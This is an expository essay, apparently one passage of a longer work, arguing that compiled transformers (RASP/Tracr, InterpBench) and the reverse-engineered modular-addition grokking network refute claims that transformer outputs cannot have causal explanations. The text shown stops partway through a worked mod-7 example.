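# Compiled and fully reverse-engineered transformers as counterexamples to impossibility claims

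## What the impossibility claims say and what would refute them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Nearly all recent large language models are transformers. Someone with a copy of such a network can read every number in it and repeat every operation it performs, yet still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Some writers have concluded that a transformer's outputs can never have a causal explanation, only a plausible story told afterwards.

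Two kinds of network serve as counterexamples. The first is the compiled transformer, which a compiler builds by turning a written program into weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. The explanation therefore exists before the network does. The second is a small transformer that learned a task from data, such as addition modulo 113, and whose algorithm researchers then recovered from the weights. How much either kind proves depends on exactly what someone claims is impossible, and people who seem to agree have made quite different claims.

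### How a transformer turns tokens into an output

A transformer receives text as tokens. For example, a model might split "camembert" into "cam", "emb" and "ert" (Millière and Buckner, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*). A lookup table, the embedding, then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a shared channel. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

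An attention layer contains several attention heads that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, and the softmax function turns these comparisons into weights A(i,j) that sum to one over j. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σ A(i,j)·v(j), multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. In a language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP layer that follows applies a nonlinear transformation to each position's vector separately.

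After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, repeats the pair of layers 96 times.

A transformer with all its layers removed is easy to understand. It multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, so only the present token can affect the prediction. At best, it stores how often each token follows each other token ("Barack" raises the score of "Obama"), and a reader can take that table straight from the weights. Attention layers add more paths from input to output. Elhage and colleagues could make sense of networks with one or two attention layers but reported much less success with MLP layers.

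### How an intervention tests an explanation

A causal explanation describes the internal steps that produce an output, and investigators can test it by changing those steps and seeing how the output changes. This notion of cause comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner put it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed. Neural networks suit this test unusually well because an experimenter can set any internal number to any value and rerun the network as often as needed.

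The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or replaces part of a network to test what that part does. It gives evidence that correlation alone cannot. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes during a run. But a probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

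Ablation also has limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If an experimenter alters the activations at some layer and the refusal rate changes, she can conclude that altering that layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. But several different hypotheses about the network can fit the same result, so she can't conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts.

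A more demanding test checks what a part of the network represents as well as whether it affects the output. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a hidden unit, L3, before adding the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the partial sum should be 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the partial sum should be 9 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter reruns the first input but overwrites L3 with its value from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network must output 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct answer for either input. Any other output counts against the hypothesis. A hypothesis that passes this test on all inputs can be called a description of the mechanism. Networks can answer every ordinary question correctly and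 still fail the test because they compute their answers in some other way.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

The complaint that explanations of neural networks are only "post-hoc" conflates two claims. One is that the explanation came after training or after the output, and the other is that it doesn't match what the network computed.

The ambiguity goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separated transparency, or how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, or what else we can learn from the model. Lipton wrote that post-hoc interpretations might explain predictions without showing the mechanism behind them. He added that the division was not absolute, since some analysis done after training is meant to establish what the parameters do.

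*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a clear example of an inaccurate explanation. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. The simple model may therefore predict nearly every COMPAS score and still misrepresent how COMPAS computes them.

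Reverse engineering also happens after training, but it need not share that defect. If an investigator reads an algorithm off the weights and correctly predicts what each ablation and swap will do, the explanation is post hoc only in its timing. A compiled transformer's program exists before its weights do, so it is not post hoc even in that sense.

Critics of post-hoc interpretability methods do not really claim that these methods must fail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the current case against them on behalf of Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into training instead. It argues that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not push a network towards parts that a person could name. It reviews the standard methods, including probes and feature-importance scores, and finds that none comes with a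 guarantee, but it also says that each "can in principle succeed". Reverse engineering could meet the paper's definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The paper adds the condition that training must have prepared the network for the altered states, since otherwise the experimenter may be measuring how it behaves when broken. The theoretical results that critics cite are also narrow. Those in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) concern importance measures, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and do not cover every explanation someone might give after training.

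### Explanations that a model gives of itself

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply does not explain the answer. To produce the reply, the model just runs again and predicts likely next tokens. A genuine explanation would draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model cannot access these while it writes the reply, the reply cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not help. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe. One of his examples is a New York lawyer who filed court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

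The conclusion depends on that "if". In a transformer, attention heads at later positions read the residual stream at earlier ones, including the positions where the network was computing O, so part of the record is available to them. Experiments on whether models use it have had mixed results so far.

Some studies suggest that models can describe themselves to some extent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to predict facts about a target model's internals, and found that models did this better for themselves than other models did for them. (Fine-tuning changes the explainer, so an altered copy was describing the original.) *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones, but concedes that this does not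 show the explanations give the real criteria. Other work is more sceptical. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that positive conclusions go further than the evidence supports, since a model may notice that something is unusual without monitoring its own internal state. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

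The latest studies intervene on models instead of only asking them about themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a disturbance into a model's activations and identifies internal components that influence whether the model reports it, and at which position. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to count a self-report as grounded only if it shares an internal cause with the behaviour it describes, and tests a measure of this on 32 pairs of fine-tuned models. Sarkar's argument seems too strong as a proof of impossibility, but it is a good warning against trusting a self-report before someone has checked it against the mechanism.

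In any case, the claim does not apply to investigators. Sarkar says outright that there is no shortage of explanations of language models based on their mechanism. He may be too generous, since his examples include SHAP, an importance measure that Madsen and colleagues list among the methods without guarantees. But he clearly does not support the view that transformers are inexplicable.

### Why a complete trace does not settle the matter

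The claim that no transformer's output has a causal explanation is trivially false if taken literally. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that deep networks are closed, deterministic systems whose causal relations are all known. Anyone can list every multiplication in a forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. This list is a complete account of real causes, and it can be used to predict the result of any intervention.

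It is also useless to a person. Millière and Buckner mention that the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, has 70 billion parameters. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication per token, so a reader who checked one multiplication a second would need about 2,200 years to follow a single token. Such a network lacks what Lipton called simulatability, which means that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with a loan decision based on a hundred features of the applicant. A report that names only the top two features leaves out the other 98, while one that includes everything "is just a copy" of the network.

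An interesting impossibility claim must therefore rule out more than a trace of the network's computation, either an account that is shorter than the network or one that a person can understand. An account can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a form of compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

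Their paper also offers the most explicit standard for what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network. It must meet four criteria:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself and not the larger product around it, with its prompts, tools and sampling rules.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions that help a person predict it.
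- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process step by step from input to output, without unexplained gaps. Correlations do not qualify, nor do statements of what a part is for.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible test could show it to be wrong.

They also define a stricter notion of faithfulness than the usual one, based on their view that a network's internal workings already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which investigators can try to extract. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, and ProPublica's model of COMPAS could nearly meet that standard. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate steps of the explanation closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

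The bare trace seems to pass all four criteria, so compression has to be a separate requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open whether a good compression always exists. A network might compute with "alien concepts" that no human could grasp. They call the opposite conjecture, that everything important in such systems is humanly understandable, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they offer no argument that it is true.

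### The claims, from boldest to most modest

With the trivial case out of the way, "explanation" can mean an understandable causal account that survives interventions. The impossibility claim then comes in four versions:

1. No transformer can have such an explanation.
2. No trained transformer can have one.
3. No large, general-purpose transformer can have one.
4. No capable network can have one that is both short and complete.

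No published theorem states the strongest version of the impossibility claim, and the writers who come closest to it claim less. Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system cannot be explained, even in principle, but he also says that narrow systems in restricted domains, such as tic-tac-toe players, are explainable and comprehensible.

Rudin makes the strongest claim about trained networks: "Explanations must be wrong." She is writing about black boxes, which for her include most deep networks, and by an explanation she means a second model built to imitate the first. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would already have been interpretable. On a strict reading, no counterexample could refute this claim, because any network that someone manages to explain stops being a black box. Madsen and colleagues give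 a better reason to expect trained networks to be hard to explain, which is that training does not require understandable parts, but they draw no conclusion about impossibility from it.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) defends the version of the claim about large general-purpose models with a proof by contradiction. If a large language model could be fully explained, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Such a rule set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down if-then rules. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so the rule set cannot exist.

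The weak step is the appeal to history. The rules that failed in the 1980s were written by people from their own knowledge, so their failure is weak evidence about rules that someone might extract from a network that already works. Cheng also argues that language models are continuously coupled systems in which all variables act on each other at once, leaving no clear causal chain for discrete language to describe. He rules out complete explanation but allows that research can build "local causal understanding". Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have voiced a related but more practical doubt about explaining large models from the bottom up.

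On the most modest version of the claim, partial explanations may still be true and useful. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues informally that a complete trace of a network with millions of nodes is too complex to understand, and that any simplification sacrifices faithfulness. The theorems concern this version. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an AI system which performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful, and recommends giving up complete faithfulness. Cheng cites a related "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs.

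The claim "No model can explain itself" is about who gives the explanation, so it does not belong on this scale. It could be true of a network that outsiders understand perfectly.

### What a single example can refute

Explaining one member of a class refutes the claim that no member can be explained. The example need not be typical, useful or large, but it must belong to the class, and its explanation must meet the standard of explanation used in the claim.

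A compiled transformer is not trained, so it can count only against the boldest version of the claim, which covers all transformers. A small network that learned its task from data can also count against the version about trained transformers. Neither can refute Cheng's thesis, however completely it is explained, because that thesis is about large general-purpose models.

Compiled and fully reverse-engineered transformers can weaken arguments that large language models are inexplicable. For example, if the argument is that attention and MLP layers mix everything with everything, a fully explained network made of the same layers shows that this reason is not enough. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs support from something that large models have and small ones lack, such as their size or the variety of what they learn.

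One short and complete account of one network would refute the claim that no network has such an account, if the claim is stated without conditions. But the theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* has a condition about the complexity of the environment, and a network that computes a single sum may not meet it. The account must also be complete. Rudin remarks that an explanation which is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an account that leaves even a small part of a network unexplained is not yet a counterexample.

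Examples cannot refute some of the published claims. Yampolskiy holds that *some* decisions of *some* systems will defy explanation, which would be consistent with a thousand explained networks. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training come without a guarantee, and no number of successes would supply one.

A compiled transformer that sorts a list outputs a sorted list and no statements about itself, so understanding it completely doesn't answer Sarkar's question about self-explanation. A counterexample would be a model whose statement about its own computation changes, for the right reason, when an experimenter changes that computation.

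## Transformers compiled from written programs

Compiled transformers start as programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Each of its basic operations corresponds to a part of a transformer, so programmers can write only what a transformer could carry out. The compiler Tracr turns the RASP code into weights. One standard example, frac_prevs, is three lines long, so a reader can follow it by hand from source code to output.

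### The RASP language

A RASP program consists of sequence operations, or s-ops, which are functions that take an input sequence and return another sequence of the same length. Two s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`, are built into the language. On the input "xacx", `tokens` returns the letters x, a, c, x and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2, 3. These correspond to the embedding, which places each token and its position in the residual stream.

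An elementwise operation transforms each entry of a sequence without using the other entries. For example, `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1 for a four-token sequence in which only the first and last tokens are "x". MLP layers perform these operations in a transformer, since they process each position separately.

A program moves information between positions with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and returns the answers as a table called a selector, which is the attention pattern. `aggregate` then takes a sequence of values and, at each position, averages the values the selector picked out for that position. To reverse a word, a programmer selects for each position the one equally far from the other end and aggregates the tokens, which returns the selected token unchanged because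 each average covers only one token.

Attention can only average, so a RASP program has to compute the length of a sequence indirectly. It puts a 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, then averages over all n positions to get 1/n. An elementwise operation inverts this to give n.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A selector must also evaluate each pair of positions independently, as an attention head does. Weiss and colleagues wrote a compiler that works out how many layers and heads a program needs but does not generate the weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles another such language, modelled on the production systems of cognitive science.

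### How Tracr produces the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, went the rest of the way. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps.

1. It builds a graph of the computation, with `tokens` and `indices` at one end, the output at the other and a node for each operation.
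2. It lists the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are. Here `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and select-aggregate pairs become attention heads.
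4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after those it depends on. Tracr does this with rules of thumb, so the layout is correct but sometimes larger than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and stacks the layers. The model now exists in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension still has a name.
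6. It converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices, including separate query, key, value and output matrices for the attention heads.

To translate a selector into query and key weights, Tracr relies on storing each categorical variable, such as a position, as a one-hot vector. This vector has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and 0 in the rest. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query position's vector, a matrix W_QK and the key position's vector. If both vectors are one-hot, the product is one entry of the matrix, so Tracr can copy the selector's rule into W_QK as a table. For `prevs`, the entry for query position i and key position j is 1 if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise.

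Softmax must then turn these scores into an average over only the selected positions. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, so a selected position gets 100 and an unselected one gets 0. After softmax, an unselected position has a negligible e^−100 times the weight of a selected one. A RASP selector may select no positions, but softmax weights always sum to one, so Tracr puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input and gives it a score of 50. This token takes nearly all the weight if the selector selects nothing, and at most about 10^−22 of it otherwise.

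The MLP that computes `is_x` is a lookup table. The token is one-hot, so the first weight matrix can assign a hidden unit to each possible token, and only one of these units turns on. The second matrix holds the table's entries, which are 1 for "x" and 0 for every other token. For a function of two categorical variables, the hidden layer encodes pairs of values instead. For numerical inputs, the MLP approximates the function. Its first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges, and its second gives an output for each range. Tracr computes which values can occur in its second step, so it can place the ranges around them.

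### The compiled program on the input "xacx"

The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, including each token's identity and position, and one of these twelve is always 1 so that later layers can use it as a constant. The other two store the values of `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and start at zero. The table shows how the values for the four letters change through the model, omitting the beginning-of-sequence token.

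| Stage | Dimensions written | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token | `tokens:x` = 1 | `tokens:a` = 1 | `tokens:c` = 1 | `tokens:x` = 1 |
| Embedding | position | `indices:0` = 1 | `indices:1` = 1 | `indices:2` = 1 | `indices:3` = 1 |
| Attention 1 | none | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | – | – | – | – |

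The second attention layer computes the averages. At the first letter it selects only that letter, so the result is 1. At "a" it averages 1 and 0 to get 1/2, at "c" it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3, and at the last letter it averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get 1/2. The unembedding then reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They are there because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, but this program needs an MLP followed by an attention head.

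### Why the program is a causal explanation

An experimenter can use the three lines of code to predict how changing the network's internal values will affect its output. Suppose she runs "xacx" and, after the first MLP layer, overwrites `is_x` at the letter "a" with 1. The outputs must then be 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. If she instead leaves `is_x` alone and erases the 1 in `tokens:x` at the first letter, the outputs should not change, because the second attention layer takes its values from `is_x` and no later step uses the token itself. Anyone can confirm both predictions from the weights.

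Tracr derived the weights from this explanation, so it is not post-hoc in either sense. It is also much shorter than a list of the network's multiplications, and a person can understand it. So the strongest impossibility claim, that no transformer can have an understandable causal explanation, is false.

### Is it only a program in disguise?

A compiled transformer is a set of matrices running in a standard transformer implementation without layer normalization, and nothing in that implementation refers to RASP. A sceptic could object that it is just a program in an inconvenient format and so proves nothing about neural networks, but this objection doesn't rescue the boldest claim. If having a program disqualifies a network from being a real transformer, then "no real transformer can be explained" is true by definition and uninformative about transformers.

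A written network can also be explained without its source code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network (not a transformer) that plays the video game Breakout. They then gave two language models the weights and the game's rules and code, and asked them to translate the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. When told nothing about the game, the models still recovered programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation.

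The objection is stronger as a point about relevance, because compilation needs a program and nobody has one for most of what language models do. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Goworek and colleagues saw the same limit on a much smaller task when they asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra's attempts averaged about 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%.

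Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier to explain:

- Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and Tracr reserves them in every layer even if only one layer uses them. Trained networks probably reuse dimensions for several purposes.
- There is no layer normalization, the step in most transformers that rescales each position's vector before a layer reads it.
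- Attention heads compare only categorical variables, and each head either selects a position or ignores it. A trained head can attend to positions in any proportion.
- Most of the weights and activations are exactly zero.
- The program computes a definite answer, while a language model computes probabilities for the next token.

Even when a task has a short program, training often finds another solution. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight of their tasks, using the number of layers and heads their compiler predicted. Nearly all reached more than 99% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, a version of counting how often each token occurs. On reversal, one head did exactly what the program prescribed, while another apparently used a different method to find the length. On sorting, a transformer with one layer fewer than the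 program needs did just as well. It seems to have counted how often each letter of the small alphabet occurred instead of comparing tokens. When the researchers also rewarded the right attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned patterns similar to the compiled ones. Trained transformers can therefore implement these programs, but training on the task alone usually doesn't lead to them.

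Layer normalization is no longer a fundamental obstacle to compiling programs into transformers. It multiplies all the numbers at a position by the same factor, which varies from token to token, so a stored 1 might arrive as 0.02 or 5. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, handles this by storing a known reference value next to each variable. The factor scales both equally, so their ratio stays the same, and a group of MLP units computes that ratio. Sah used this method to compile exact arithmetic into two pretrained language models without further training. On six-digit problems, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B then got 99.17% right and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B got 100%. But the added circuit runs in extra dimensions that Sah kept separate from the models' learned weights, so understanding it doesn't explain how the rest of Granite or Qwen works.

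Exact compilation does not guarantee an explanation. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator into 40 new layers of a larger Qwen model, and in their tests the compiled version's output matched the original's character for character. But the original was a trained network with 5.7 million nonzero weights, and nobody understands the copy any better than the original. A person can explain frac_prevs because its source is readable, and compilation only carries that advantage over into the weights.

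### What compression does to a compiled program

The least realistic part of a Tracr model is perhaps its residual stream, which has enough dimensions to store features separately. Trained networks seem to rely on superposition, where they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tested whether a compiled program still works when they compress it into a smaller space.

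They added a single matrix, W, that compresses the original D dimensions into a smaller number, d. Every layer then had to read from and write to the smaller stream through W. They trained only W, using gradient descent to minimise the sum of the output error and the squared difference between each layer's output in the original model and in the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed model to follow the program step by step.

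Compressing the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to 6 barely reduced its accuracy, but compressing it further made it worse. With 8 dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the dimension for the token "x" mostly kept separate directions, although `is_x` and the token "x" overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the task never requires telling these letters apart. The position dimensions ended up in superposition, which causes little interference because a token is never in two positions at once. Someone who knows the program can still find everything it needs in the compressed model.

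The other example, sort_unique, sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting, for each one, how many others are smaller. In the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are also the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0. To count with an attention head, Tracr makes the head attend equally to the w smaller numbers and the beginning-of-sequence token, and gives only that token a value of 1. The head's average is then 1/(1 + w), from which an MLP layer recovers w. The program stores the result, `target_pos`, as a one-hot vector, and a second attention head uses it to move each number into place.

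The compressed sort_unique model sorted almost perfectly. But when Lindner and colleagues compared its layers with those of the original, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction. They traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compressed model seems to store as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. The program therefore no longer described every step of the model's computation correctly.

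This happened even though training changed only one matrix and explicitly penalised departures from the program. It shows how a true explanation can become a mere post-hoc story. Someone who knew how the model was made and tested only its outputs would still have believed that it followed the original program. A revised program with a numerical `target_pos` may well describe the compressed model, but that is a hypothesis about a partly trained network and, like any other, needs to be tested by intervention.

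### InterpBench and more realistic weights

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the known algorithm without the artificial weights. They used the compiled transformer, unchanged, as a teacher for a new one, which started without the program and learned all its weights by gradient descent.

The method trains a new network with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input. It makes the same swap in the teacher and in the matching part of the new network, and penalises the new network if the two outputs differ. An ordinary error term keeps the new network's answers correct when no values are swapped.

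Even with these two penalties, parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the program can still influence the answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that this does happen. They therefore added a third penalty, which applies whenever a swap in one of these unassigned parts changes the output. They called the full method Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) and used it to make 86 small transformers. The teachers for 85 of them came from Tracr. The last one follows a simplified version of an algorithm that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

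The weights SIIT produces look much more natural than Tracr's. For frac_prevs, a histogram of one weight matrix closely resembles that of a normally trained transformer, while nearly all of Tracr's weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues also used a program to search for the important parts of each network, then ablated the rest. The SIIT models lost accuracy in much the same way as normally trained models, while the Tracr models' losses were less similar.

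The known algorithm may not fully explain these models. In the 16 that the researchers studied most closely, swapping activations in the unassigned parts had almost no effect, which is what the training rewards. Replacing a part's activations with their average gave similar results, but setting them to zero did not. In one model, zeroing the median unassigned part changed 75% of the outputs. They say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts the network in states it never otherwise enters.

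The frac_prevs model raises the same doubt. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all its unassigned parts at once, only 28.9% of its outputs stayed within 0.1 of the originals, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25. Those are large errors for a fraction between 0 and 1. Ablating so much at once can push a network into unusual states, so this result does not prove that the unassigned parts do any of the counting. It does show that the three-line program, which predicted the effect of every intervention on the compiled model, does not do so for this one.

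Later work has used SIIT, Gupta and colleagues' method, with mixed success. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, then used SIIT to make 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so one program can have many sets of weights, although a correct program cannot account for a variant's mistakes. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 Tracr programs and kept only the 8 models that passed their check. *MIB* (2025), another set of tests for interpretability methods, reports that training one such model took 70 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

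Better training would not remove a more basic doubt about realism. To be sure which algorithm a network has learned, researchers have to force it to learn that one, and the resulting network may be unlike those trained in the ordinary way. Natural-looking weights are only partial evidence against this worry. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and each perform a single task, with too few features to show superposition. They recommend InterpBench as a minimum test, since a method that cannot find the right algorithm in these models will not give faithful results in large ones.

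Gradient descent produced all the weights of an InterpBench model, so it is literally a trained transformer. But the researchers built the explanation into the training, which penalised every departure from it that they sampled. Someone who claims that trained transformers cannot be explained will reasonably ask for a network that learned from examples alone, without anyone choosing its algorithm.

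## A trained transformer reverse-engineered: addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using only examples. They then worked out from the weights of one of these networks how it computed its answers.

Unlike the makers of the Tracr and SIIT models, the researchers who reverse-engineered this one did not choose its algorithm, so a sceptic cannot say that they found only what they had put there. Training rewarded only correct predictions, and the model learned a method that most people would not think of for adding two numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) said, "I never told this model, 'learn this trig based algorithm.'"

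### The network and its sudden improvement

The task is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign). The network produces 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible answer.

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The residual stream is 128 numbers wide, and there is no layer normalization. The model has roughly 225,000 weights in total.

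There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight therefore stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table of sums. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Sudden success on unseen inputs long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. OpenAI researchers first reported it in January 2022, after accidentally letting networks train for much longer than usual, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). Grokking makes this network a good subject for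 reverse engineering because a network that gets some 8,900 unseen sums right must have learned a rule, whereas a memorised table might have no explanation shorter than itself.

### How the network adds by rotating

The rule treats the numbers 0 to 112 as angles spaced evenly around a circle. Starting at 0 and turning through the angle for a, then the angle for b, leads to their sum modulo 113, since a full turn is the same as subtracting 113.

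The network carries this out in four steps.

1. **It turns each number into an angle.** The angle for a is w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle once, and at frequency 14 it goes around 14 times. The network stores the angle as two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The embedding is a lookup table, so it can hold these values directly.

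2. **It adds the angles.** Since it has only cosines and sines to work with, it has to use two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

   These require multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. The attention and MLP layers do this.

3. **It compares the total with every possible answer c.** A third identity gives the score:

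   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so fixed output weights can compute the score. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

4. **It repeats this at several frequencies and adds the scores.** The logit for c is approximately Σ α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), where α_k is the weight that the network gives to frequency k.

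Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later researchers call it Clock.

The arithmetic is easier to follow by hand with a smaller modulus. For a = 3 and b = 5 modulo 7, the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The third identity then gives a score for each candidate.

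| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
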